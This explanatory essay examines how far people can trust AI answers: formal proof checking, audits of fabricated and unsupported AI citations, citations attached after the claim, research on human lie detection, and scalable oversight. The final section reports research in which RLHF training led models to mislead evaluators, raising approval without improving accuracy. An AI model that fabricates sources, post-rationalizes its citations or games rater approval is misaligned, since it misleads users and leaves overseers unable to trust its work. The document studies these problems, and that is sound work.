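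None of the three came with Lean code. Lean is good at catching this kind of slip because it rejects any proof with a step that doesn't follow. When Lean accepts a proof, the likelihood ratio is very large, since it should hardly ever accept a proof of something false. The reader can then accept the result without following the argument, whether or not Burge was right that such knowledge is a priori.

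But the reader does need to know *what* Lean has checked. The Xena Project blog gives a two-line definition that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no whole numbers above zero satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The code doesn't exclude zero, so a = b = c = 0 makes the statement false. An expert would spot this at once, but some statements are much longer. Axiom, an AI company, announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose statement in Lean depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions. The blog's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the important ones. According to the post, by far the best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's system managed to prove the theorem from them.

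Code can also prove less than the paper it accompanies. Of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered every result. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, it promised formal versions of "many of the proofs", with more to follow. But a reader who saw that a paper "came with Lean code" and looked no further could wrongly assume that the code proved the main theorem.

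Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a small test of the same problem. The website had 26 Lean files supporting results it called machine-checked. Six separate checking programs accepted all 26 files, but 13 English statements on the site went beyond what the files proved. More checking programs would not have helped, because the errors were in the English text. The site has since corrected them.

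The checking program can have faults. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers, that Lean accepted because of a bug. Leonardo de Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) reports that an old version of nanoda, a checker another programmer had written independently, also accepted it, but only because of a different bug. Nanoda was therefore a partly independent check that happened to be wrong too. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean because its author had adapted the relevant part from Lean's code, which made it what Goldman calls a non-discriminating reflector on that point. De Moura's team had a fix ready an hour after receiving the bug report.

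Lean's developers have since added a checker called con-leche, along with a proof that it is consistent. De Moura explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that Claude wrote the program and the proof under close human supervision. The original Lean checker checked the proof, which also assumes that the underlying set theory is consistent. This slightly resembles C. A. J. Coady's circle, in which one witness vouches for the next, but the remaining assumptions are few and people can inspect them. A bug in the software that turns con-leche into a running program could still cause errors, so the developers also made a version in another programming language that is unlikely to have the same bug.

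A formal proof doesn't show that the written proof beside it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that an AI system translating a proof succeeds when the proof checker Lean accepts the result, so it can replace a faulty step with a different one that works. They found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, does not correspond to the written proof. They also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, though a particular translation can still be faithful. If the theorem is stated correctly in Lean, the Lean proof establishes it whether or not the two proofs match. But a student who wants to learn from the written proof *why* the theorem is true still has to trust that proof or follow it step by step.

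Most people will never run a checker. When an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, mathematicians and programmers rushed to test it. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that they turned to con-leche, a checker he had just created. Everyone else believes the theorem on those people's word. But anyone with a suitable computer can repeat the check, and a person who found a flaw in a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have a strong reason to announce it.

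## How often AI citations support the claims attached to them

No program can check whether a drug study supports a sentence about ibuprofen as conclusively as the proof checker Lean can check each step of a proof, so researchers have estimated how often AI citations fail. A cited study may not exist, may not contain the claim, or may support only a weaker one. Even when a study fully supports the claim, the AI may not have used it to produce that claim.

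### References that do not exist

In 2023, a New York judge imposed a $5,000 fine on lawyers who had cited court cases invented by ChatGPT in *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawsuit against an airline. The airline's lawyers exposed the fabrication when they couldn't find the decisions. Many other lawyers have since made the same mistake, and a public database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed several hundred such cases by the end of 2025. Courts are unusually good at exposing invented references because each side has a motive to look up what the other cites, whereas no opposing side checks the citations when a patient asks an AI about ibuprofen.

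Later models still often invent references when they write them from memory. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) found that ten models invented between 11% (GPT-5 mini) and 57% (Claude Haiku 4.5) of their references. *GhostCite* (2026) put the range at 14% to 95% for 13 models. Letting the models search online made no consistent difference, perhaps because a model that can search may still write a reference from memory.

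Assistants that search mostly cite web pages, and a program can test whether a web address works. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, did this for ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. They looked up each dead link in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. If the archive had a copy, they concluded that the page had gone offline, and if not, that the system had probably invented the address. By this test, 3% to 13% of the links were invented, depending on the system. The highest rate came from a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that works as a *deep research agent*, which runs many searches and writes a long report. The archive doesn't hold every page, so some of the addresses counted as invented may have been real.

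In a second test, of three systems, medicine was one of the worst subjects for dead links. About 17% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links in healthcare and medicine were dead, compared with 4% in mathematics. This fault is easy to repair. When Rao and colleagues gave the systems a tool for testing links and let them correct their answers, the share of links the tool confirmed as broken fell below 1% for each system.

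Invented references also get into scientific papers when researchers write with AI and don't check every entry. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Some real references fail this search because of misprints or missing records, so Zhao and colleagues measured how much the failure rate had risen since before ChatGPT. By August 2025 it had risen by 0.27 percentage points in PubMed Central, a collection of peer-reviewed biomedical papers, and by 1.91 points at SSRN, which hosts working papers in law and the social sciences. They estimated that four such collections would gain about 147,000 invented references in 2025. When they followed 2,241 biology preprints through peer review to publication, 85% of the invented references remained.

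An audit that Topaz and colleagues published in *The Lancet* found far fewer. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) reports that they identified a fabricated reference in one in 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. The average paper in Zhao's PubMed Central sample cites 51 works, so a rate of 0.27% would mean about one invented reference for every seven papers. Both audits show the problem growing quickly, but their estimates of its size differ enormously. This must be partly because Topaz and colleagues counted individual fabrications, while Zhao and colleagues estimated an excess statistically. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) also found growth at one computing-education conference, verifying 3 invented references in the 2025 papers and 17 in the 2026 papers.

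Automatic citation checks can go badly wrong. In January 2026 H. Kemal İlter reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models could not be traced. After a reader's question, İlter withdrew the figure in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026). The original program had garbled many references when reading them from PDF files, and none of the 939 citations it flagged was fabricated. The corrected count was 13 fabrications among 9,012 references, or 0.14%, and 11 of the 13 were in two papers.

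The original program had also missed all 13 real fabrications. Nine of them combined parts of genuine works with invented details, and two of those carried the genuine paper's correct identification number, so looking up the number would have seemed to confirm them. Audits can therefore overcount or undercount fabrications. Zhao's method of subtracting the earlier failure rate removes errors that stay constant over time, but it doesn't find fabrications that closely resemble real titles.

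### Real pages that do not say what is claimed

In an early study of AI search, Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang (2023) had people check answers from four systems, including Bing Chat. Citations fully supported only about half of the sentences, and about a quarter of the citations did not support the sentence they were attached to.

More recent figures for short answers look better. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) examined 98,020 claims from the summaries that Google places above its search results. The cited pages failed to support 11% of them. The methods behind the older and newer figures differ too much to show how far AI search has improved since 2023. Xu and colleagues also found that the quality of a source had little to do with whether it supported the claim. A patient who sees a link to a respected hospital therefore can't assume that the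 hospital's page says what the summary says.

Long reports seem to do much worse. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models search the web as deep research agents and write reports with links. A program divided each report into sentences, matched them with their links and fetched the linked pages. Each citation then received three yes-or-no scores:

- whether the link opened;
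- whether the page was about the same subject as the claim;
- whether the page supported the claim's specific facts, numbers and dates.

A language model gave the scores for relevance and support. The researchers had adjusted the judge for support after reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand. A citation failed on support if the page contradicted the claim, didn't mention it or left the judge uncertain. The results for seven of the models were:

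| Model | Link opens | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99% | 91% | 69% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98% | 92% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95% | 83% | 45% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | 87% | 39% |
| OSS-120B | 84% | 69% | 24% |

Citations in GPT-5.4's reports almost always linked to a working page on the right subject, but about half the time the page did not support the sentence that cited it. This is the main change since 2023, when a lawyer could have exposed ChatGPT's invented cases by searching for their names. Now someone has to read the cited page to notice that it doesn't support the claim.

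Newer models sometimes scored lower than older ones. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 54% on support, well below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored below GPT-5.2. The three open-source models often failed to produce a report with usable citations.

Onweller and colleagues also varied how many times a model could use its search tools. 79% of GPT-5.4's citations supported their claims when the limit was two uses, 46% when it was ten, and 17% when it was 150. Claude Opus 4.6's rate fell less, from 80% to 74% to 58%. The links still worked and the pages were relevant. Onweller and colleagues suggest that a model with too many sources mixes up which source each fact came from. If so, a patient who pays for a longer, more thorough report may get worse citations.

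These percentages need to be treated with caution. The paper reports using 130 questions, but success rates such as 83.3% and 96.7% are impossible with 130 and fit 30, so each model probably answered about 30. The program also applied a link at the end of a passage to every earlier sentence in the passage that had no link. It may therefore have marked citations as failing to support sentences they weren't meant to cover, and longer reports could contain more of these sentences. All the models tested have since been superseded. The study is better evidence that a citation with a working link can fail to support its claim than it is of how often today's citations fail.

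### When a program does the checking

Support scores depend heavily on the judge. In *CiteGuard*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o as a judge of citations from human-written computer-science papers. It never accepted a wrong citation, but it accepted only about 17% of the right ones when it saw just the cited paper's abstract, and at most 38% when it saw the full text.

An auditor who used such a judge would find a support rate of 38% for a set of perfect citations. In general, if a judge accepts a share *r* of good citations and no bad ones, and the true support rate is *s*, the audit will report

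r × s

so a reported rate of 30% from this judge would mean a true rate of 0.30 / 0.38, or about 79%. Onweller's judge was presumably much better than this, since the researchers had compared it with human judgments, but their paper gives no error rate for it.

Choi and colleagues explain that the model often lacked specialist knowledge and made mistakes when terminology differed slightly. For example, a judge that failed to recognize ibuprofen as an NSAID would reject the inpatient study as a source for the patient's warning.

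CiteGuard lets the model look for evidence by retrieving the sentences around a claim and searching the full text of papers. Choi and colleagues tested it on 130 excerpts from computer-science papers, each with one citation removed, to see whether it could find the missing paper. The best version succeeded 68.1% of the time, close to the 69.2% success rate for people. Human reviewers judged that some of the papers scored as wrong answers supported the claim equally well.

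This result is encouraging, but finding the paper an author had in mind is a different task from deciding whether a given page supports a claim. The method also did much worse outside computer science. A version with another model found only 28% of the missing papers for biomedical excerpts, although the test included just 20 such excerpts.

Scores also depend on whether the program can open the page. Many academic publishers block automated visitors. Rao and colleagues found that 99.7% of blocked links worked in an ordinary browser, so they didn't count them as dead. In one of their tests, up to 17% of a model's links were blocked. Onweller and colleagues counted blocked links as not working. One audit could therefore fail a citation to a medical journal that another would leave out.

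### News answers

Journalists have done much of the checking of AI citations to news articles. In March 2025, Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reported a test in which eight AI search tools had to identify the articles that excerpts came from. They got more than 60% wrong, and some often linked to pages that didn't exist.

A broader study, the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, followed in October 2025. The EBU, an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC and journalists from 22 media organizations in 18 countries to judge how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, and sourcing was the most common cause. According to the trade-press report *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*,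 31% of answers had serious sourcing problems and 20% had major errors of accuracy. Gemini had a significant problem in 76% of its answers.

The 45% can include accurate answers with serious sourcing problems, so it isn't a rate of false answers. The EBU and BBC also compared the BBC's results alone with an earlier BBC study and found that the share of answers with a significant problem had fallen from 51% to 37%.

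The audits of 2026 measure somewhat different things, so they don't show whether that improvement continued. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes a test by the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. They put 30 questions based on false stories to six chatbots and four search engines. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a Kyiv monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots were more likely than the search engines to challenge the false stories, but a chatbot can reject a false story and still attach a poor citation.

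The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff judged the answers to 22 of the questions by hand for *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the central falsehoods about sensitive civic topics. But the chatbots named their sources inconsistently and sometimes presented outdated information as current.

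### Sources that say something weaker

Full Fact also found chatbots describing rules that apply in only one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied throughout the UK. A source for the narrower rule would be real and relevant but wouldn't support the broader claim.

The same thing happens when models summarize research. Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 AI summaries with the original texts. They looked for summaries that turned a result about the people in a study into a claim about people in general, changed the past tense to the present, or turned a finding into advice. With the lithium study, the steps might be:

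1. NSAIDs raised lithium levels in these inpatients.
2. NSAIDs raise lithium levels.
3. People who take lithium should not take ibuprofen.

Most of the ten models overgeneralized even when told to be accurate. DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases. The odds of a broad generalization were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in those written by humans.

A generalization can go beyond the cited study and still be correct. Other studies and the drug regulator's label support the second sentence about lithium, and doctors have good reasons to give the advice in the third, but the cited study alone establishes neither. The patient can't tell from the answer how much the system added to the study's findings. A yes-or-no score doesn't show this either, because the judge must either pass a citation that supports part of a claim or treat it like one that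 supports nothing.

An answer can also overstate a source by leaving out its warnings. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) cites an earlier audit in which the vast majority of Google's AI Overviews on baby care and pregnancy omitted basic medical safeguards. If a system correctly reported that some patients take an NSAID with lithium, but left out the label's advice to have more frequent blood tests, every sentence in the answer would be supported and the patient could still come to harm.

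### Citations attached after the claim

When a system writes the warning about ibuprofen from memory and then links to the regulator's label, the citation supports the claim but gives a false impression of where the claim came from. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this *post-rationalization* in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. They define a citation as faithful only if the system had retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document causally affected what the system wrote.

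A patient who opens the label and reads the warning loses little, since the label is good evidence regardless of how the system came to link it. Patients who don't open it lose more, because they are relying on the system to have read it for them. If the regulator changed its advice, a system that had used the label would change its answer, but one that answered from memory would repeat the old advice and might cite the new label for it.

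The patient can't see which of these happened. As *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) points out, a model can produce identical text either way. Researchers therefore change what the model reads and observe what happens to its citations. Wallat and colleagues did this in three steps:

1. A model answers a question from five retrieved passages and cites them.
2. The researchers copy a few words from the answer into a passage that the model had not cited for that statement.
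3. They ask the question again and see whether the model now cites the altered passage.

The added words carry no real information, so they shouldn't lead a model to cite the passage. But Command R+, which its developer had trained to cite sources, cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the passage was random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

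Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a much smaller model and added a control that measured how often the model would have cited each passage without the added words. For passages the model had already cited elsewhere in its answer, the control rate was 100% by definition, so a raw figure like Wallat's 55% may show very little. For relevant but uncited passages, the effect was real but smaller than Wallat's. The added words moved the citation in 9% to 15% of cases on three sets of questions drawn from Wikipedia, and in 3% on a set drawn from other web pages.

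In one example, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added four words from this answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited that summary, although the article about Ledger was still available.

This shows that the model sometimes chose its citations by matching words. It doesn't prove that the answer came from memory, because a model could take a fact from one passage and credit another. A more direct test is to remove a passage and see whether the answer changes. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) reports that a model credited a passage 98% of the time when the passage had influenced the answer, but also 65% of the time when it hadn't.

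*Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026) reports a similar gap in legal reasoning. Seven models had to name the law behind each verdict, and were then given the same facts with an unrelated legal question. In tests based on European human rights cases and US Supreme Court opinions, the verdict changed only 30% to 77% of the time. Some unchanged verdicts may have been correct, since the same facts can breach two laws or neither, and each test used only about 30 cases. Still, the fact that a model named a law was poor evidence that its verdict depended on that law.

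Training can reduce the problem if it targets the citations themselves. Khan and Bhuyan compared their model with three search agents that other researchers had built from it by rewarding correct answers, and the agents' citations were no more faithful than the model's. The training in *Did the Model Use That?* instead taught the model to report whether a passage had affected its answer. Before this training, the model credited 65% of the passages that had made no difference to its answer. Afterwards it credited 21% to 38% of them, and still credited 86% to 92% of the passages that had made a difference.

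## Whether readers can tell good answers from bad

The patient sees a sentence about ibuprofen and a link, but not the results of any tests researchers have run on either. Fricker thinks the patient should monitor the source for signs of dishonesty or incompetence. Goldberg and Henderson require that the patient would notice a defeater if there were one. Psychologists can test whether people do these things, but most of the evidence concerns human speakers.

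### How well people monitor one another

In the usual lie-detection experiment, people watch or listen to statements, half of them honest and half lies, and judge which are which. Graham, in *Deception detection research*, describes an analysis of 206 such studies with more than 24,000 judges. On average they were right 54% of the time, while guessing at random would give 50%. Police officers did no better than students. People also look for the wrong signs. In a survey covering 75 countries, the most common belief about liars was that they avoid eye contact, which is unrelated to lying.

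Michaelian (2010), in *In defence of gullibility*, and Joseph Shieber both concluded that monitoring can't do the work Fricker gives it. Michaelian draws on figures showing that judges believe 77.9% of honest speakers, but also 65.1% of liars. If half of all speakers are lying, the share of believed speakers who are honest is

(0.5 × 0.779) / (0.5 × 0.779 + 0.5 × 0.651) ≈ 54%

If half of speakers are honest, a hearer who trusts everyone is right 50% of the time. If 90% are honest, which is probably closer to ordinary life, a hearer who trusts everyone is right 90% of the time, and one who monitors speakers is right 91.5% of the time. How often hearers are right therefore depends almost entirely on how honest speakers are.

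Fricker replied that a skill can fail in one setting and work in another. Mistakes made in a room full of holograms and trick mirrors, for example, don't show that eyesight is unreliable. Outside the laboratory, hearers also know something about the speaker's record and role, and can ask whether the speaker has a motive to lie.

Graham rejects the first point, because the studies include recordings of real police interviews, and judges did no better when liars had a strong motive to succeed. In an experiment by the psychologist Timothy Levine, students had a chance to cheat at a quiz for money and then had to say whether they had. People who watched the recordings judged 56% of the honest denials and 53% of the false ones correctly. But they also believed 95% of the honest confessions, which supports Fricker's second point. People rarely confess to things they haven't done, so the judges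 didn't need to read anyone's face. (They believed most of the false confessions too, but Levine had asked for those.)

The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry lists Dan Sperber and Paul Harris among those who defend hearers. Sperber argues that speakers are honest largely because hearers are vigilant. Hearers can miss most lies and still catch enough to make lying risky for a speaker's reputation. Harris and other psychologists have found that young children are less gullible than one might expect. Preschoolers who see one adult name familiar objects correctly and another get them wrong tend to prefer to learn new words from the first. Michaelian, in *The evolution of testimony*, answers Sperber with a view closer to Reid's, which attributes the reliability of testimony mostly to speakers' honesty.

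The way people catch lies in practice fits Sperber's view better than the idea that hearers watch for signs of nervousness. When researchers asked 202 students how they had discovered a recent lie, 32% had relied on information from other people, 18% on physical evidence and only 2% on the liar's behaviour. Most had found out after the conversation. The sample was small and unrepresentative, though a later study of police officers and other adults in Spain found much the same. A lie discovered later can still damage the liar's reputation, but the hearer may already have acted on it.

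### What is left to monitor in an AI answer

Someone reading an AI's answer can't hear a hesitant voice or see shifting eyes, but people learn little from these cues anyway. The way the answer is written may be a bigger problem. Levine found that some people seem sincere whether or not they are lying, because they are confident, friendly and engaged and give plausible explanations. A chatbot's answers, including false ones, commonly have all these features.

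The loss of the other cues matters more. A model has no reputation at stake during the conversation, and readers may not be able to tell from the sentence about ibuprofen whether the company has an interest in the answer.

A citation could make up for much of this, but only if the patient looks at it. It immediately provides outside information that people usually get only after a lie has had time to mislead them.

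### An experiment on citations and trust

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) tested how citations affect trust. In March 2024 the researchers paid 303 people to ask ten questions each, on any subject. GPT-4 supplied the answers, which the researchers cut to three sentences. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

Each participant saw answers with no citations, one citation or five. Some of those who saw citations got valid links, meaning links from a Google search for pages relevant to the answer. The rest got random links that belonged to other people's questions. Each citation appeared only as a number, and participants had to move the mouse over it to see the web address.

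Average trust was 7.73 with no citation, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. One citation raised trust nearly as much as five did, and the difference between the two was small enough to be chance.

The evidence that random citations increased trust is less clear than Ding and colleagues suggest in their summary. After adjusting for participants' age, education and other characteristics, they found that valid citations raised trust by 0.39 points compared with no citation, and that random citations scored 0.27 points lower than valid ones. Random citations therefore raised trust by only about 0.13 points. Ding and colleagues didn't test that difference directly, and it could easily be chance.

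Even the gap in ratings between valid and random links is puzzling. Participants looked at a web address for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, or about 10%. For the other 90%, a random link looked exactly like a valid one. To lower the average by 0.27 points, participants would have had to cut their ratings of the answers they checked by nearly three points, and they did not. Some of the gap may come from chance differences between the two groups of 87 and 110 people. The tests also treated ten ratings from one person as if they came from ten people, which makes every difference look more certain than it is.

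Of the 197 participants who saw citations, 83 checked at least one. They gave lower ratings to the answers they checked. Ding and colleagues draw on Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone partly means no longer monitoring them, and suggest that people check when they already have doubts. Checking could also have caused the doubts, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

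When participants checked a random link, their average trust in the answer was 7.55, not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers without citations. The irrelevant link apparently added no trust once they had looked at it, and it shouldn't have. But citing an unrelated page is also a reason to doubt the system, and participants who had seen such a link trusted the system's next few answers about as much as before. Goldberg and Henderson's alert hearer should have become at least a little more suspicious.

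The researchers counted someone as checking a citation if the mouse merely passed over its number. People who saw five citations were much more likely to check one (59 of 101, compared with 24 of 96), but a row of five numbers is also easier to touch by accident. The researchers didn't record whether anyone read a cited page. They measured how much people trusted the answers but not whether the answers were true, so the experiment can't show whether people trusted the right ones.

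### How often people open sources

People open sources even less often in ordinary use. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When a Google search produced an AI summary, users clicked a link in the summary on 1% of visits and an ordinary search result on 8%. When there was no summary, they clicked an ordinary result on 15% of visits.

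The comparison is observational, and Google shows summaries more often for long searches and for questions, which people may treat differently anyway. Pew also reran the searches in April to find the summaries and recorded at most three links from each, so it will have missed some clicks. But even if the true figure were several times higher than Pew's, it would still be low.

A low rate of checking isn't always a fault, since someone asking how long a film is has little need to read the source. It would be more worrying if people didn't check the answers that mattered, but Pew's figures don't separate searches by importance. Ding and colleagues found no significant difference in checking between political, factual and complex questions, but their participants probably had little at stake in any of them. A patient asking about lithium might well be more careful.

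### Whether people prefer well-supported answers

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes from people who put a question to two anonymous AI systems, most of which could search the web, and chose the better answer. Answers with more citations tended to win. For about 800 of the conversations, a language model judged whether each cited page supported its claim. In a statistical model of the votes, supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, where zero means no association. Citations that contradicted the claim had no clear association with votes. Voters seemed to like an irrelevant citation almost as much as a supporting one. This is a correlation, so voters may have preferred answers with many citations for other reasons.

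Researchers seem to be more discriminating. *SciArena* (2025) ran a similar comparison of answers to scientific questions, with 102 researchers who had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers. The number of citations hardly affected their votes (0.04, compared with 0.21 in Search Arena). Supporting citations made them favour an answer more (0.16), and irrelevant or contradicting ones made them favour it less, by almost the same amount.

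Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena votes, accounting for the answers' length and content. The researchers who cast the votes slightly preferred answers that drew on a wider variety of sources, but preferred answers with fewer citations overall. In a smaller set of 169 comparisons, judges with doctoral-level training penalized answers whose citations didn't match the reference list, a fault readers can see without opening any of the sources.

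Evaluators don't always judge scientific answers this carefully. *OmniScientist* (2025) reports that answers with more citations consistently scored higher in its own evaluation, even when they barely discussed the works they cited. Answers that explained a few important papers often did worse. The SciArena researchers had an hour of training and were there to judge answers, so they may have read more carefully than they would when looking something up for themselves.

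### When trust follows accuracy

A reader can trust AI answers more without getting any better at telling which ones are true. Suppose that 80 of 100 answers are true, and that a reader believes three-quarters of the true ones and three-quarters of the false ones. The reader then has 60 true beliefs and 15 false ones. If citations make the reader believe nine-tenths of both kinds, the numbers rise to 72 and 18. The reader has learned more truths and accepted more errors, but is still right about 80% of what they believe. If citations instead helped the reader to believe 72 of the true answers and only 6 of the false ones, that share would rise to

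72 / (72 + 6) ≈ 92%

Only the second change shows that the reader has become better at telling true answers from false ones.

Experiments from 2025 found that citing sources can either mislead readers or help them avoid wrong answers. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Haiwen Li and Sinan Aral found that links and citations increased people's trust in AI search results even when the links were wrong or invented. But in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 308 participants answer factual questions with an AI system's help, and found that they relied less on wrong answers when the system provided sources. Explanations without sources made participants rely more on both right and wrong answers.

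These results are compatible. Someone who has to get an answer right has a reason to use the sources, and a good source can expose a wrong answer, while someone who only rates an answer may just notice that it has links. Li and Aral's links were also invented, so following them could not have corrected a reader.

Expressed uncertainty can help in the same way, but only if it varies with the chance of error. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (2025), by Sofia Eleni Spatharioti and colleagues, people compared products using either an AI search tool or an ordinary search engine. Those who used the AI tool worked faster but relied on it too much when it was wrong. When the tool used colours to mark information that might be incorrect, people spotted many more of the errors and made better decisions.

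Li and Aral also found that highlighting the system's confidence made people less willing to trust the results, whether the confidence was high or low. Such a display makes people more cautious but doesn't help them choose between answers.

The wording of an answer also affects how much people trust it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues compared a model's accuracy with people's estimates of it. People overestimated the model's accuracy when they read its usual explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no better. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's own confidence, people's estimates came closer to its real accuracy and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Such wording would help a patient asking about drug interactions only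 if the model's confidence on that subject was a good guide to whether its answers were right.

### Which readers benefit

Many readers never look at the sources an AI system cites. For them, a citation mostly makes a claim look better justified. They usually don't know whether the system cites sources more often for true claims than for false ones, and citations raise their trust by about the same amount whether or not it does.

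A reader who glances at the web address does somewhat better, because that is enough to spot a random link. But the address doesn't show whether a working page on the right subject supports the claim.

Opening the cited page gives readers a much better reason to believe a claim, if they can understand the page. A pharmacist who opens the study of psychiatric inpatients sees that its finding about NSAIDs covers ibuprofen. A patient who searches the abstract for "ibuprofen" finds nothing, and might reject a correct warning despite checking it carefully. The regulator's label would be a better citation for this patient because it names ibuprofen.

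## Trust when the overseer cannot check the answer

A patient who can't follow a study can take it to a pharmacist. The company that trains the AI system relies on people to judge its answers, but many of them know no more about lithium than the patient does. Suppose a rater compares two replies to a patient who asks about taking ibuprofen with lithium. One warns against it in a single sentence, while the other says that an occasional tablet is fine and cites three studies. With only a few minutes and no training in pharmacology, the rater prefers the reply with the studies. Training on that preference makes the model slightly more likely to reassure the next patient.

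Researchers use the term *scalable oversight* for the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks whose results the supervisor can't judge without help. In mathematics, a proof checker can sometimes judge the result, but no program can do the same for most questions in medicine, law or research.

Overseeing an AI system whose answers cannot be checked is a problem of testimony because the overseer must decide whether to believe a source that knows more. But unlike a patient's decision about whether to believe the system, the overseer's decision changes it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual form of training on ratings, a second model called the reward model learns to predict the ratings, and developers adjust the main model so that its answers score well with the reward model. Over many rounds, the main model comes to produce whatever answers raters tend to believe.

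### What training on approval does to the reasons for trust

A reductionist overseer would want a track record. Overseers can build one from questions whose answers they know, and then rely on the system for questions whose answers they don't. Magnus's objection to calibration applies here, since a source can be good on familiar subjects and bad just beyond them. Training adds another difficulty. Suppose it has produced either a model that aims at correct answers or a model that aims at answers its grader will mark as correct. Wherever the grader can tell right from wrong, the two behave alike. If each would get 99% of such questions right, then 1,000 correct answers multiply the odds between the two possibilities by

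(0.99 / 0.99)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 1

The record is strong evidence that the model *can* answer such questions, but no evidence about which of the two models the overseer has, and the two may behave very differently once the grader can't check. Fricker wanted hearers to ask why a speaker said something as well as how often the speaker had been right. Overseers need to ask why even more than patients do.

Training also weakens the anti-reductionist's default trust in testimony. Burge let hearers presume sincerity unless they had evidence of special interests. Training on approval has an effect similar to such interests, even if the model has none, because it reinforces whatever made raters believe the answers. Anyone who knows this has some reason to doubt an answer before reading it, as they would with a salesman on commission. The doubt is small on subjects that raters know well, where the easiest way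 to win approval is to be right, and it grows as raters know less.

Monitoring can also fail to remove the errors that are hardest to notice. If raters catch clumsy errors and miss subtle ones, training removes the clumsy ones and leaves those an alert hearer is least likely to notice. This limits Sperber's argument that vigilant hearers keep speakers honest by making lies risky. Training can also affect Lackey's two conditions differently. It can give hearers better-looking reasons to trust answers, by making them clearer, longer and better referenced, without making the answers more reliable.

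### When approval rises and accuracy does not

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens in practice. In a reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Evaluators had the story but only three minutes to decide which answer was right. In a programming task, they had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct and could run their own tests on it. The researchers compared each model before and after training on a reward meant to imitate human approval.

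Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct answers barely changed. The evaluators got worse at their job:

| Task and reward | Evaluators wrong, before training | Evaluators wrong, after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward based on general chatbot ratings | 41% | 48% |
| Reading, reward based on ratings for this task | 43% | 59% |
| Programming | 31% | 46% |

With two answers to choose from, an evaluator who is wrong 59% of the time would do better to toss a coin.

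With the general reward, evaluators accepted 46.7% of wrong answers before training and 70.2% afterwards. To see what a developer might make of this, suppose that half of a model's answers are right throughout and that evaluators accept 90% of those. The approval rate then rises from 68% to 80%, which looks like progress. But the share of approved answers that are right falls from

0.45 / (0.45 + 0.23) ≈ 66% to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.35) ≈ 56%

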